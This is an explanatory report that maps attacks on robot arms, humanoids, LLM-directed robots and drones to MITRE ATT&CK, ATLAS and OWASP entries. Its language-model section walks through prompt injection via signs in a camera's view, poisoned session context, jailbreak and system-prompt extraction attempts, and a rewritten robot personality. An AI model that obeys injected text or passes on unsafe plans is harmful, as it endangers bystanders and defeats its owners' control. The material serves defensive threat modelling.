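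Akerbeltz (2019) was cruder. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics wrote it to demonstrate ransomware, malware that locks a system until the owner pays, on Universal Robots arms. Their paper, *Industrial robot ransomware*, describes the break-in, the move across the network to the arm and the takeover. The team also accused several robot makers of ignoring their security responsibilities.

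Disclosure has improved somewhat. Universal Robots handled the 2026 flaw with Claroty and CISA, had a patch ready when it published the advisory and thanked the people who found it. Plants also now have a shared vocabulary for such attacks in the ICS matrix, which did not exist at the time of either demonstration. The underlying weakness has changed less, since in 2026 an arm from the same maker still ran commands from anyone who could reach the right port. More arms are also networked now. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), a trade-fair article prompted by the flaw, contrasts them with the old robot cell and its fence, controller and emergency stop.

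Attackers also appear to be interested in motors. MITRE's *Modify Parameter* (2020) (T0836) includes Stuxnet, which changed the maximum speed of motors, and INCONTROLLER, a set of attack tools that can change the settings of servo drives. Robot arms depend on these drives to control the position and speed of their motors precisely. Neither example is an attack on a robot, but both are much closer to one than the theft of an office password.

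### From a changed setting to a moving arm

The entry for Modify Parameter covers changes to the values that control how industrial devices act, such as how long a motor runs. It matches the experiments of Quarta and colleagues almost exactly. The five types of equipment listed as targets include no robot, but the entry still applies directly because an arm's controller is an industrial control device in the ordinary sense.

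MITRE defines Manipulation of Control (T0831) as manipulating a physical process, and lists changing parameters as one method. An incident report on an arm with tampered parameters could therefore use T0836 (Modify Parameter) for the attacker's action and T0831 for what the arm did.

Whether Loss of Safety also applies depends on what the setting was protecting. If an attacker raises an arm's speed limit from 250 millimetres per second to one metre per second, the arm can move four times as fast and hit with 16 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. If the arm is in a cage, the fence and interlocked gate still keep people out, so the attacker has impaired the process but not the safety system. If it is a cobot with no fence, the speed limit may be the main protection for the person next to it, and raising it is then a direct case of Loss of Safety.

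Calibration attacks are harder to classify. An error of half a degree at the shoulder of an arm with a one-metre reach moves the tool by about nine millimetres, which affects quality on most jobs and safety on a few. But if the controller uses the same joint readings to keep the arm inside a virtual boundary, the boundary moves too, and the safety function works correctly from a wrong position. A false GPS signal can mislead a drone in a similar way without any change to its settings. Loss of Safety is an awkward label for the calibration attack, because the attacker has not touched the safety function itself.

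Universal Robots says that exploiting CVE-2026-8153 in the Dashboard Server compromises the controller, with a high impact on its integrity and availability, but does not say whether an attacker could then change the arm's safety limits. Mapping the flaw to Loss of Safety would therefore go beyond the published evidence. Exploitation of Remote Services (T0866 in the ICS matrix) is a safe choice.

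### The listed defences on a factory floor

MITRE's *Safety Instrumented Systems* (M0812, 2019) recommends adding a system of sensors, logic and a final control element that responds automatically to hazards and runs on a separate network from the equipment it guards. In a robot cell, this could be a light curtain wired to a safety controller that cuts power to the arm. An intruder who controls the arm still can't stop the light curtain from working, provided they can't also reach the safety controller. In the Triton attack, according to MITRE, the intruders sent unauthorised commands to the safety controllers themselves.

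A cobot without a fence makes this harder. It relies largely on speed and force limits for safety, and engineers set those limits through the arm's own software. The maker can build in separate hardware to enforce the limits, but a plant cannot easily add it later.

**Mechanical limits** work whatever an attacker has done to the controller, because they do not depend on software. MITRE's *Mechanical Protection Layers* (2020) (M0805) gives interlocks, rupture disks and release valves as examples, and advises using as few digital parts as possible. For an arm, the equivalents are a fence, a gate whose switch cuts the power when it opens, and steel stops that limit how far a joint can turn. The owner can install these, but they do not prevent the kind of sabotage in the 2017 experiments, since an arm can make a slightly crooked weld while staying within the limits.

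**Segmentation** would have been the best protection against the PolyScope flaw before the patch. If the arm's network accepts connections only from machines that need access, an infected office computer cannot reach the Dashboard Server. An attacker could still get in through a permitted machine. For example, if a plant uses the Ethernet port to link cobots to a management computer, an attacker who takes over that computer can reach every arm it manages.

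Communication Authenticity (M0802), which calls for authenticated commands, would partly protect the arm against false instructions sent from outside. For equipment that cannot check signatures, MITRE ATT&CK also lists Access Management (M0801), in which a gateway in front of the device checks each user's identity. Factories can buy such gateways. Neither measure helps once the attacker is running commands on the control box, because the false instructions then start inside the arm.

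The most useful defences against changed settings are more modest. MITRE recommends that controllers let only certain people change parameters, and that plants be able to verify the integrity of any change (Audit, M0947). Under Manipulation of Control, it also recommends keeping protected master copies of configurations (Data Backup, M0953). An engineer who regularly compares an arm's calibration with such a copy would catch a change too small to see in the arm's movement.

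The detection advice for Modify Parameter also works better on an arm than the advice in earlier cases did on vacuums and humanoids. The advice is to raise an alert when a new value is outside the documented safe range or comes from an unapproved source, and to ignore changes that match planned maintenance. An arm that does one job for months has a documented range, and a factory has maintenance schedules. A small calibration change could stay within the range, so checking the source matters more for such changes.

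### Treating a humanoid as industrial equipment

If plants can protect arms this well, it seems sensible for a company that buys a humanoid to treat it as industrial equipment too. That would mean assessing the risks before the robot first starts, marking out its working area, training its operators, putting it on a separate network, making a named person responsible for updates, and not setting it up from a personal phone.

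This is good advice inside a factory. Following it would have kept most strangers out of Bluetooth range of a G1, and it makes someone responsible for installing a fix when there is one. It also sets out what to do when an update breaks something, which owners of consumer devices usually have to work out alone.

The advice is much weaker on stopping the robot. A typical industrial arm has a fixed base and brakes that clamp its joints when it loses power, so it stays still after an emergency stop. A walking humanoid that loses power will probably fall. Several ICS defences assume that the machine has a safe state it can reach. For instance, according to MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) (M0818), a program that receives an invalid value should fall back on a predetermined safe value or enter a "known safe state".

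Industrial engineers know that some machines are dangerous to stop suddenly. An uncontrolled shutdown caused the damage at the German steel mill, and the trams' emergency stops injured the twelve people in Łódź. The usual answer is a planned shutdown sequence, which a humanoid could also have: stop walking, crouch or sit, then cut the power. But this requires working balance software, which on a G1 runs on the same computer that an attacker takes over with UniBLEed. An arm's brakes work without the controller. To get the same protection, a humanoid would need a second, independent computer that could bring it down safely, or an overhead hoist, which makes sense in a laboratory but defeats the purpose of a walking robot.

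A humanoid also lacks a fixed task. Engineers can specify the safe speed and reach of an arm that loads a press. A general-purpose humanoid may carry boxes and later open doors for visitors, and the same arm movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on who is standing nearby. Checks on individual values would catch an extreme walking speed but not a normal step in the wrong direction.

A fence cannot protect people from a robot that works among them. A humanoid in a shop or hotel is more like a cobot than a caged arm, because it relies on speed and force limits that an attacker may be able to change. A factory can train the people who work beside a cobot and control who comes in, but shoppers have had no training. A shop also has nobody to carry out the ICS mitigations that rely on engineers or field technicians. Treating a humanoid as industrial equipment is therefore sound for the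 network and for a closed workplace, but it is not enough to justify deploying the robot in public.

Giaretta and Loutfi instead apply the ICS tactics Lateral Movement and Impact to the parts of a single robot, as though it were a small plant. This fits the wording reasonably well, since MITRE ATT&CK defines Lateral Movement as moving through an ICS environment and many robots contain several computers. An attacker who went from the computer that handles speech to the one that drives the legs would be moving laterally. Segmentation would then mean a barrier between those computers, which only the robot's maker can build but which could be more valuable than a firewall around the whole machine.

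This approach makes the term "Lateral Movement" less clear, because the term also covers one G1 hacking another. A report that uses it for both has to state whether the attacker moved between robots or within one. An intruder who gains root access on a single computer has not moved laterally in either sense.

The mapping below covers industrial robot arms, and its last row covers humanoids. Fences and mechanical stops count as measures the owner can apply, even if the owner bought a cobot to avoid needing them.

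| Attack step | Technique | Fit | Listed mitigation | Could the owner apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands through the Dashboard Server (PolyScope 5) | Exploitation of Remote Services (T0866), ICS | Direct | Update Software (M0951); Network Segmentation (M0930), among others | Yes |
| Change a speed limit or calibration value | Modify Parameter (T0836), ICS | Direct | Audit (M0947); Authorization Enforcement (M0800), among others | Partly; the owner can compare settings with a master copy, but access rules depend on the controller |
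| Make the arm move wrongly as a result | Manipulation of Control (T0831), ICS | Direct | Communication Authenticity (M0802); Data Backup (M0953), among others | Yes, but signed messages do not help once the attacker is on the controller |
| Remove the limit that protects people | Loss of Safety (T0880), ICS | Direct for a cobot's speed limit; strained for calibration | Mechanical Protection Layers (M0805); Safety Instrumented Systems (M0812) | Yes for a fence; separate limits inside a cobot have to come from the maker |
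| Lock the arm for ransom (Akerbeltz) | Loss of Availability (T0826), ICS | Direct | Data Backup (M0953), among others | Yes |
| Injure a person | No entry | None | None | Fences and mechanical stops work |
| Shut down a walking humanoid so that it falls | Device Restart/Shutdown (T0816), ICS | Strained | Authorization Enforcement (M0800), among others | No; maker |

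## Robots directed by language models: ATT&CK combined with ATLAS and OWASP

An engineer writes a factory arm's program in advance, so an attacker who wants a different movement has to change the program, a setting or a command. A language model directing a robot makes a new plan for each task, based on the operator's instruction, a description of what the cameras show and a set of standing rules. Much of this input is text, so an attacker who can add their own text to it may be able to change the plan without breaking into any computer.

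Security researchers call this prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the instruction to the model directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in something the model will read later, such as a web page. ATT&CK had no technique for either until October 2026, so researchers have combined it with two lists made for AI.

### What ATLAS and the OWASP list cover

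ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. Like ATT&CK, it has tactics and numbered techniques. The two share some tactics, such as Reconnaissance, which MITRE's ATLAS data file links to the ATT&CK tactic of the same name. Most of the techniques are different. Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), for example, covers altering an image so that recognition software misidentifies it, and AML.T0054 covers jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disregard its safety rules.

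ATLAS lists indirect prompt injection as AML.T0051.001. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has a copy of this entry titled *Indirect*, which covers "text or multimedia" that reaches the model through a separate channel. "Multimedia" is broad enough to include a picture from a robot's camera, although the entry's examples are databases and websites. As with Location Tracking, D3FEND lists no artifacts for this technique, so the entry doesn't lead to any defences.

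MITRE has recently extended ATLAS to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools and acts on its own. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques. One is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material the model consults, and the effect can outlast a single conversation. Practical work on ATLAS still focuses on office software. Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, describes playbooks for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, and its initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

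The OWASP LLM Top 10 is a shorter list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Its first entry is Prompt Injection (LLM01). Improper Output Handling (LLM05) means the application acts on the model's output without checking it, and Excessive Agency (LLM06) means the model can do more than its task requires. ATT&CK has no natural place for LLM05 and LLM06, because they are developers' mistakes and ATT&CK techniques describe what attackers do.

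According to the security vendor WitnessAI, OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS gives it a separate number. A mapping that uses both lists may therefore label the same act twice.

### A ground robot with six points of entry

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies all three catalogues to one design. A ground robot sends its sensor readings by radio to an edge server, a computer close to where the robot works. The edge server combines the readings with the operator's task and sends them to a language model in the cloud. The model returns a plan, and the edge server turns it into commands for the robot. A fixed camera gives a wider view of the workspace, and outside services supply information such as maps and weather.

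The team analysed the design on paper, without building the robot or attacking one, and they name a test on a physical robot as a next step. They drew a diagram of the data flows, marked the edge server and the robot as protected areas, and found six points where data crosses a boundary. They assume that the attacker starts without control of any computer in the system, and they treat the cloud model as an adviser that may give unsafe output at any time. The study does not cover groups of robots or poisoned training data.

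At each crossing they applied STRIDE, a checklist named after six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or posing as someone or something else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or being able to deny an action because no reliable record exists
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining more rights than one should have

Not every type of threat applies to every part of a system. An attacker can alter, read or cut off a video stream, but a stream has no privileges to escalate, so the team checked data flows only for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. They checked programs for all six types of threat. They then labelled each threat with an ID from ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, ATLAS or the OWASP list. The table shows a selection.

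| Crossing | Conventional attack, with ATT&CK number | Attack through perception or language, with ATLAS or OWASP number |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Log in with stolen credentials (T1078) | Inject a prompt through the task instruction (LLM01) |
| Edge server and cloud model | Replace the plan on its way back (T1557, T1565.002) | The model returns an unsafe plan and the server passes it on (LLM05) |
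| Fixed camera and edge server | Substitute another video source (T1557) | Make the software misread a person or barrier (AML.T0043); put an instruction in view (LLM01, AML.T0051.001) |
| Outside services | Return false map or weather data (T1565.002) | Put an instruction in a reply that the model reads (LLM01) |
| Edge server and robot | Alter a command, or replay an old one (T1557, T1565.002) | Send out an unsafe plan (LLM05); use skills outside the mission (LLM06) |
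| Robot and surroundings | Blind the camera (T1499) | Change the scene so that the robot misjudges where it can go (AML.T0041) |

ATT&CK applies directly where the attacker intercepts traffic or steals credentials. In Adversary-in-the-Middle (T1557), the attacker gets between two machines and reads or changes what they send each other. This definition covers the link between the edge server and the robot without changes, because they exchange network messages like any other computers. Valid Accounts (T1078) also applies unchanged when someone logs in as the operator. The defences carry over better than they do for household robots, because an organisation that runs its own edge server can encrypt the links and require a second login factor without waiting for a robot maker.

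Some of the team's other ATT&CK matches are looser. They put access keys left in the server's memory under Credentials In Files (T1552.001), although memory is not a file. They put missing records under Indicator Removal (T1070), which covers attackers deleting traces, although the problem is a flaw in their design, which has no tamper-evident records to delete. This flaw matters after an accident because investigators could not tell whether the operator, the model, a camera image or an intruder had caused the movement.

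They also classify jamming the robot's radio link under Enterprise denial-of-service techniques. Block Communications: Wi-Fi (T1695.003), the ICS sub-technique used above for the Vision 60 robot dog, seems a closer match. Jamming a robot also poses a different danger from taking down a website, since a robot without a fail-safe may keep repeating its last action.

### From a sign to a movement

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three attacks from entry to movement. The one that passes through the fixed camera shows most clearly why they needed several catalogues:

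1. The attacker places text, or a specially made picture, where the fixed camera will see it.
2. The edge server's vision software turns the image into a written description of the scene, which now contains the attacker's content.
3. The edge server adds this description to the prompt, next to the operator's task and the safety rules, and sends it to the cloud model.
4. The model treats the attacker's content as an instruction and returns an unsafe plan.
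5. The edge server checks that the plan has the right format, converts it into commands and sends them.
6. The robot carries out the commands.

The team classifies step 1 as ATLAS's Craft Adversarial Data, and the injection in steps 2 to 4 as OWASP's LLM01 and ATLAS's AML.T0051.001. The failure at step 5 matches OWASP's LLM05. They use ATT&CK only if the attacker also alters the video on its way to the server (T1565.002), which the attack doesn't require. The attacker needs no password, malware or network connection, so there may be no intrusion for a security team to detect.

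Altered images are an old problem in robotics, but they used to cause recognition errors, such as a robot failing to see a barrier. In a robot directed by a language model, the vision software's output becomes text in a prompt, so an image can change the robot's whole plan.

Published experiments by other researchers support parts of this chain. Instructions inside images can take over the output of models that read both text and pictures. RoboPAIR made a robot take harmful physical actions, and BadRobot had similar results on several robotic systems. But Nagaraja and colleagues did not run the full sequence from camera to movement, so it is still unclear how often it would succeed on a working robot.

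The other two chains start differently but end the same way. In the shortest, the operator's own instruction carries the attack. In the other, the cloud model queries an outside service that returns a false notice. This happens inside the model provider's systems, so the edge server has no record of it. Attacks can also last beyond one task if the false content gets into the server's stored session notes, because the server will add it to later prompts. ATLAS's AI Agent Context Poisoning fits this well.

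Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK, ATLAS and the OWASP list each address one layer of a robot directed by a language model, and that none fully captures how the layers interact. They regard a single taxonomy as an open research problem. Their conclusion is sound for the material they used, but they included only the Enterprise matrix from ATT&CK. The ICS matrix has techniques for the last step, such as Manipulation of Control (T0831), and others for damage and loss of safety. Adding it would fill part of the gap, though analysts would have to stretch its definitions to cover a robot outside an industrial plant. ATT&CK has also changed since their paper came out in April 2026.

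### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the target

Until recently, ATT&CK's entries on AI were nearly all about attackers who use it. Version 19 added some techniques of this kind. In Query Public AI Services (T1682), according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, attackers ask a chatbot to research their targets. Generate Content (T1683) covers making false documents, voices or pictures, with or without AI. AI appears as a victim only in an example within a new entry on invisible text characters, which attackers can use to hide prompt injections in emails and documents.

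ATT&CK's existing techniques already describe most of what attackers do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps misuse of Anthropic's models to ATT&CK. According to TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, the study covered 832 banned accounts and matched 13,873 actions to 482 techniques. Listing a network's user accounts is the same technique whether a person or a model types the commands. For the same reason, Azdoufal's use of an AI coding assistant on the DJI Romo needed no new technique.

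In v20, MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the Enterprise matrix. It also added a campaign involving an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. This is probably the intrusion described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, in which an unknown attacker used Claude and GPT models as tools against several Mexican government bodies and a municipal water utility.

Two of the new techniques target AI. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) as new in v20, both under the Execution tactic. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also lists prompt injection among the additions, along with data theft through AI agents.

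| Technique | Release | What the attacker does | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | v19 | Researches targets with a chatbot | Tool |
| Generate Content (T1683) | v19 | Makes deceptive text, sound or pictures, sometimes with AI | Tool |
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | v20 | Gives a model malicious instructions | Target |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | v20 | Plants instructions in material that a model will read | Target |

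Before October 2026, ATT&CK had no entry for a model obeying text on a sign, so the grade was "none". T1698 now matches the act by name, but it fits robots awkwardly. ATT&CK places the technique under Execution, which treats the injected text much like malicious code that a computer runs. On a robot the result is a physical movement, and Enterprise has no tactic for that.

The known attacks also come from the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. MITRE requires this kind of real-world evidence, but no comparable report of criminals using a sign against a robot has come to light.

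MITRE could treat the sign as one more example under T1698, much as it made SQL injection a detail of a broader technique. The case for a separate sub-technique is that the defences differ. A company can limit which websites an agent reads, but a robot's camera has to capture whatever is in front of it.

### A social robot with an open settings page

An attacker can also change a robot's instructions without deceiving the model. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, tested the Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot from Pollen Robotics with a camera, microphones, a speaker and a motorised head. The robot connects by cable to a Windows PC, where a program passes conversations to a language model in the cloud.

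The program has a web settings page where the owner can give the robot a "personality". This is mainly a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anyone speaks to it. When the page was on, any device on the same network could open it without logging in.

The team first attacked the model by typing 11 hand-written prompt injections of five kinds, including attempts to extract the system prompt and bypass safety limits. They count all 11 as failures. Then they changed the personality through the settings interface, once from the PC itself and once from another device on the network. Both changes took under two seconds and required no password. The robot answered in French after one change and in Spanish after the other.

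| What the team attacked | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through typed prompts | 11 | 0 |
| The settings, from the PC itself | 1 | 1 |
| The settings, from another device on the network | 1 | 1 |
| The memory store, by calling it directly | 4 | 4 |

Akingbola and colleagues warn against comparing these rates. Eleven hand-written prompts are little evidence of how the model would withstand a long automated attack, and a settings change that works once should work every time. The count of failed attacks is also slightly generous. In one of the 11 attempts, the model saved a false claim that the speaker was an administrator. The team counts this as a failed attack because nothing unauthorised followed in that session, but the saved claim could matter later.

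The demonstration does show that the model's resistance made no difference to the settings attack. Earlier attacks, including RoboPAIR and BadRobot, had to get past the model's safety training. Here the attacker's text was in the place reserved for the owner's instructions, so the model treated it as the owner's.

The evidence covers only what the robot says. Akingbola and colleagues prominently mention spying through the camera and microphone as a possible harm in their abstract, but they did not test it or any misuse of the motors. They tested one robot with one version of the software. The attack also fails on Wi-Fi networks that stop devices from contacting each other, as many guest networks do.

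The robot's memory tool has the same weakness. It is supposed to refuse sensitive data, but this rule exists only as a sentence in the description that the model reads. When the team called the storage function without going through the model, the function accepted a Wi-Fi password, a home address, a health diagnosis and part of a payment card number.

The team examined 59 public code repositories that seemed to combine similar web tools with robots run by language models, to find out whether other developers make the same mistake. Only 12 actually did, and one of those later became inaccessible. Of the remaining 11, 10 (91%) let anyone who could reach them change something without logging in. One accepted motor commands, and another could shut down a receptionist robot. These are hobbyist and student projects, so the 91% figure does not apply to robots on sale.

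Akingbola and colleagues classify the flaw with CWE, MITRE's list of types of software weakness, and score its severity at 6.5 out of 10. They do not map it to ATT&CK, but doing so is easy. Reaching the unprotected interface over the network is Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), as with the Go2 robot dog. Rewriting the stored instructions is Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001), which covers changing stored data to influence an outcome. This conventional attack succeeded on the robot where the prompt injections had failed. A defender who consulted only ATLAS and the OWASP list could easily miss it, because neither technique is specific to AI.

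The ICS technique Modify Parameter (T0836), used above for a robot arm's speed limit, is a looser match, but its defences suit this robot well. Akingbola and colleagues recommend similar defences for personality files: a login, a log that alerts the operator to each change, and a cryptographic check that detects tampering. Their simplest recommendation is to make the settings page reachable only from the PC itself by default, as another part of the same program already was.

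### Training users and checking plans

User Training (M1017) is ATT&CK's general mitigation for attacks that rely on deceiving people. It has a weakness against prompt injection because the attacker deceives a model rather than a person. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* points out that users will probably never see the malicious prompt, and that the AI tool may seem to work normally while it follows the prompt.

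A sign in front of a camera is a partial exception, because people can see it too. Warehouse staff could learn to report unfamiliar notices, much as office staff learn to report strange emails. This would catch a crude attack, but not a picture that carries an instruction without looking like text, or a sign in a place that only the camera watches. Training may also help stop an honest operator from pasting text from an unknown source into a task. But the owner of the Reachy Mini Lite could not have noticed anything wrong until the robot started speaking French.

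Better filtering of what the model reads would help in more cases, but Microsoft (2025) describes indirect prompt injection as "challenging to mitigate". It is safer to assume that some injections will succeed and to check the model's plan before the motors carry it out.

The analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues supports this. In their shortest attack chain, a malicious instruction gets in, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before the edge server sends it. If any one of these doesn't happen, the attack fails. A check on the plan has the advantage of working the same way whether the instruction came from an operator, a sign or an outside service. No component in their design checks the plan, so safety depends entirely on the model's training, which the attacker is trying to defeat.

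To address the faults that Nagaraja and colleagues identify, the edge server could reject speeds and destinations outside set limits and refuse skills that the current mission does not need. The ICS matrix already includes similar defences, Validate Program Inputs (M0818) and Authorization Enforcement (M0800). Nagaraja and colleagues do not measure how many unsafe plans such checks would stop or how many useful ones they would block by mistake.

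The checks will work better for some dangers than for others. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) separates physical safety from semantic safety. The paper is an argument and includes no system tests. Physical safety means keeping the robot out of dangerous states such as collisions, and engineers have developed methods for this over decades. Semantic safety depends on what things mean, and a robot fails at it when it gives an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaves a blanket on a heater. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every rule that semantic safety would require. A speed limit would stop a robot from racing down a crowded aisle, but not from slowly mixing bleach with ammonia while it cleans a kitchen.

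If the check runs only on the edge server, an attacker on the radio link can change a command after the server has approved it. A final check on the robot itself would avoid this problem. A wheeled robot that rejects a command can usually stop, but this is harder for a walking humanoid.

The check also needs its own sources of information. Sinha and colleagues describe an attacker who edits warning signs out of a robot's camera images so that it enters a dangerous area. A check that relied on the same images would approve the route, but the edits would not affect a stored map of forbidden areas. Akingbola and colleagues warn that a safeguard that relies on the system prompt may also follow an attacker's changes to it. The limits should therefore be stored separately, where neither the model nor the settings page can change them.

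An organisation that builds its own planning software can add all this. The buyer of a finished robot depends on the maker to have done so, but can keep the settings page off the network.

| Attack step | Technique | Fit | ATLAS or OWASP entry | Listed ATT&CK mitigation | Could the owner apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as the operator with stolen credentials | Valid Accounts (T1078), Enterprise | Direct | Not needed | Multi-factor Authentication (M1032), among others | Yes, on its own edge server |
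| Intercept or alter plans and commands | Adversary-in-the-Middle (T1557), Enterprise | Direct | Not needed | Encrypt Sensitive Information (M1041), among others | Yes, if the robot supports it |
| Put an instruction in the camera's view | None in v19; Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), Enterprise, in v20 | None in v19; strained in v20 | LLM01; AML.T0051.001 | None in v19 | Staff can remove signs they notice |
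| Let an unsafe plan through to the robot | No entry | None | LLM05 | None | Limits on speed and area work, if the owner controls the software |
| Make the robot move dangerously | Manipulation of Control (T0831), ICS | Strained | External Harms (AML.T0048) | Communication Authenticity (M0802), among others | Yes, but it does not help, because the commands come from the real server |
| Reach the open settings interface (Reachy Mini Lite) | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), Enterprise | Direct | Not needed | Network Segmentation (M1030), among others | Yes |
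| Rewrite the robot's standing instructions (Reachy Mini Lite) | Data Manipulation: Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001), Enterprise | Direct | Not needed | Restrict File and Directory Permissions (M1022), among others | Yes, but the settings program can still write to the file |

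## Drones: false GPS and other false sensor signals

An attacker can mislead a drone that has no language model, because its flight controller acts on whatever its sensors report. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists the common sensors as gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers, GPS modules and barometers. The controller uses their readings to correct the flight in real time. In sensor spoofing, an attacker gives one of these sensors a false physical signal, and the software then works correctly on wrong data. The attacker steals no password and leaves behind no malware or altered files.

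### How a false signal misleads intact software

A GPS receiver measures how long signals from several satellites took to arrive. It uses these times and the satellites' positions to calculate its own three coordinates and the error of its clock. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres, and the satellites send them with about the power of a couple of light bulbs (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a forged signal only has to be slightly stronger than the real one for the drone to use it.

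Suppose a drone is flying north along a planned line, and a forged signal makes it appear to be 500 metres east of that line. The controller steers west until the reported position is back on the line. The drone is now 500 metres west of the line, but its logs show it on course.

A lidar, or laser rangefinder, sends out light pulses and times their reflections. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. An attacker who fires a laser at the sensor at the right moment adds a false echo, and the drone may brake or swerve to avoid an object that does not exist.

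The gyroscope in a small drone typically contains a tiny vibrating structure, and sound at its resonant frequency can shake it. The gyroscope then reports a false rotation, and the controller tilts the drone to cancel it. A false rotation reading is much more urgent than a false position. In Sabouri's comparison of robot types, a drone with corrupted sensor data becomes unstable within 50 to 500 milliseconds, which is too little time for a pilot to step in.

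### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

GPS spoofing of drones is already common in war. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) describes Ukrainian long-range drones that fly north along the Baltic coast towards Russian oil terminals near St Petersburg. Several have ended up in NATO countries. On 7 May 2026 one hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded, and on 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia. Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved Russia was deliberately diverting the drones by electronic means.

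Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad that month, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. That reach is plausible for airliners, since *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for aircraft at cruising altitude at about 300 miles (480 kilometres), where the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. A low-flying drone loses line of sight to the transmitter at a much shorter distance, so the reach against drones is probably shorter.

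The damage is well documented, but the cause in each case is less certain. Ukraine and Lithuania both have an interest in blaming Russia. Researchers from Poland and the United States independently traced Baltic interference to two sites on the Kaliningrad coast, but their findings don't show what position any one drone calculated. A drone could also drift across a border because jamming blocked its GPS, without receiving a false signal.

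Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) simulated how drones respond to spoofing patterns seen around the world, most commonly false positions that move in a circle. The drones behaved differently depending on the pattern, and some patterns caused a crash. A source of heading that did not depend on satellites helped prevent crashes.

### Candidate ATT&CK entries for a false GPS signal

Nagaraja and colleagues, whose threat model of a ground robot combined ATT&CK with ATLAS and the OWASP list, classify GPS spoofing as Transmitted Data Manipulation (T1565.002). MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) defines this Enterprise technique as one in which attackers "alter data en route to storage or other systems". One example is a group that changed bank-transfer messages on their way to a printer. GPS spoofing fits this definition only loosely, because the spoofer overpowers the real signal with a forged one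 instead of altering it. The only mitigation listed for the technique, Encrypt Sensitive Information (M1041), doesn't help drone owners, who can't control what satellites broadcast.

The ICS matrix has a closer entry, Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message (T1692.002), which until April 2026 was MITRE's *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020) (T0856). MITRE kept the definition, in which attackers "spoof reporting messages in control system environments", and "spoof" covers forging as well as altering. In the one example, the Maroochy Water Breach, the attacker also used radio, sending false data to pumping stations and a central computer over a two-way radio.

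The fit is still awkward. Reporting messages describe the state of equipment, such as the pressure in a pipe, whereas a satellite signal contains no information about the drone. The GPS receiver does report a position to the flight controller, but that report is authentic by MITRE's standard because the right device sent it.

Because of this difference, MITRE's most promising detection rule, as written, would miss the attack. The rule compares a device's reported value with an independent measurement, which is how a drone could notice a false position. But it also looks for a hardware address on the network that does not match the device, and a spoofed receiver has the correct address.

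### Why false lidar points end up in ATLAS

Nagaraja and colleagues classify false lidar points and the sound attack under Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003), a technique in a different catalogue, ATLAS. MITRE says attackers using this technique "manually modify the input data to craft adversarial data", guided by knowledge of the target model or by trial and error.

The three attacks are much alike for the attacker, who sends a false physical signal to a sensor in each case. They are listed under different catalogues because Nagaraja and colleagues use ATT&CK for conventional computing and ATLAS for attacks on perception. A GPS signal resembles network traffic because it is a message from another system. Lidar points often go to a machine-learning model that recognises objects, so false ones resemble the altered images that ATLAS was built around.

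That reasoning holds for a lidar that feeds such a model. It fails for a simple drone that brakes whenever anything is within five metres, because that drone has no model. It also fails for the gyroscope, whose readings normally go to conventional control software. Manual Modification therefore fits false lidar points only loosely, and it does not fit the sound attack on an ordinary drone.

Another ATLAS technique, Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), describes false lidar points better. In it, the attacker influences a model through the place where its data is collected, according to PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue. Its listed mitigation is Use Multi-Modal Sensors (AML.M0009). Comparing different kinds of sensor is also the obvious defence against false GPS, but the only mitigation advice under T1565.002 is on encryption.

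### What an automatic mapping makes of a drone

Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that writes threat models for organisations without security specialists. The user describes a system, and a language model from OpenAI generates threats in the six STRIDE categories. The tool then prompts the model to link the threats to ATT&CK, and the report gives a technique name and number for each threat.

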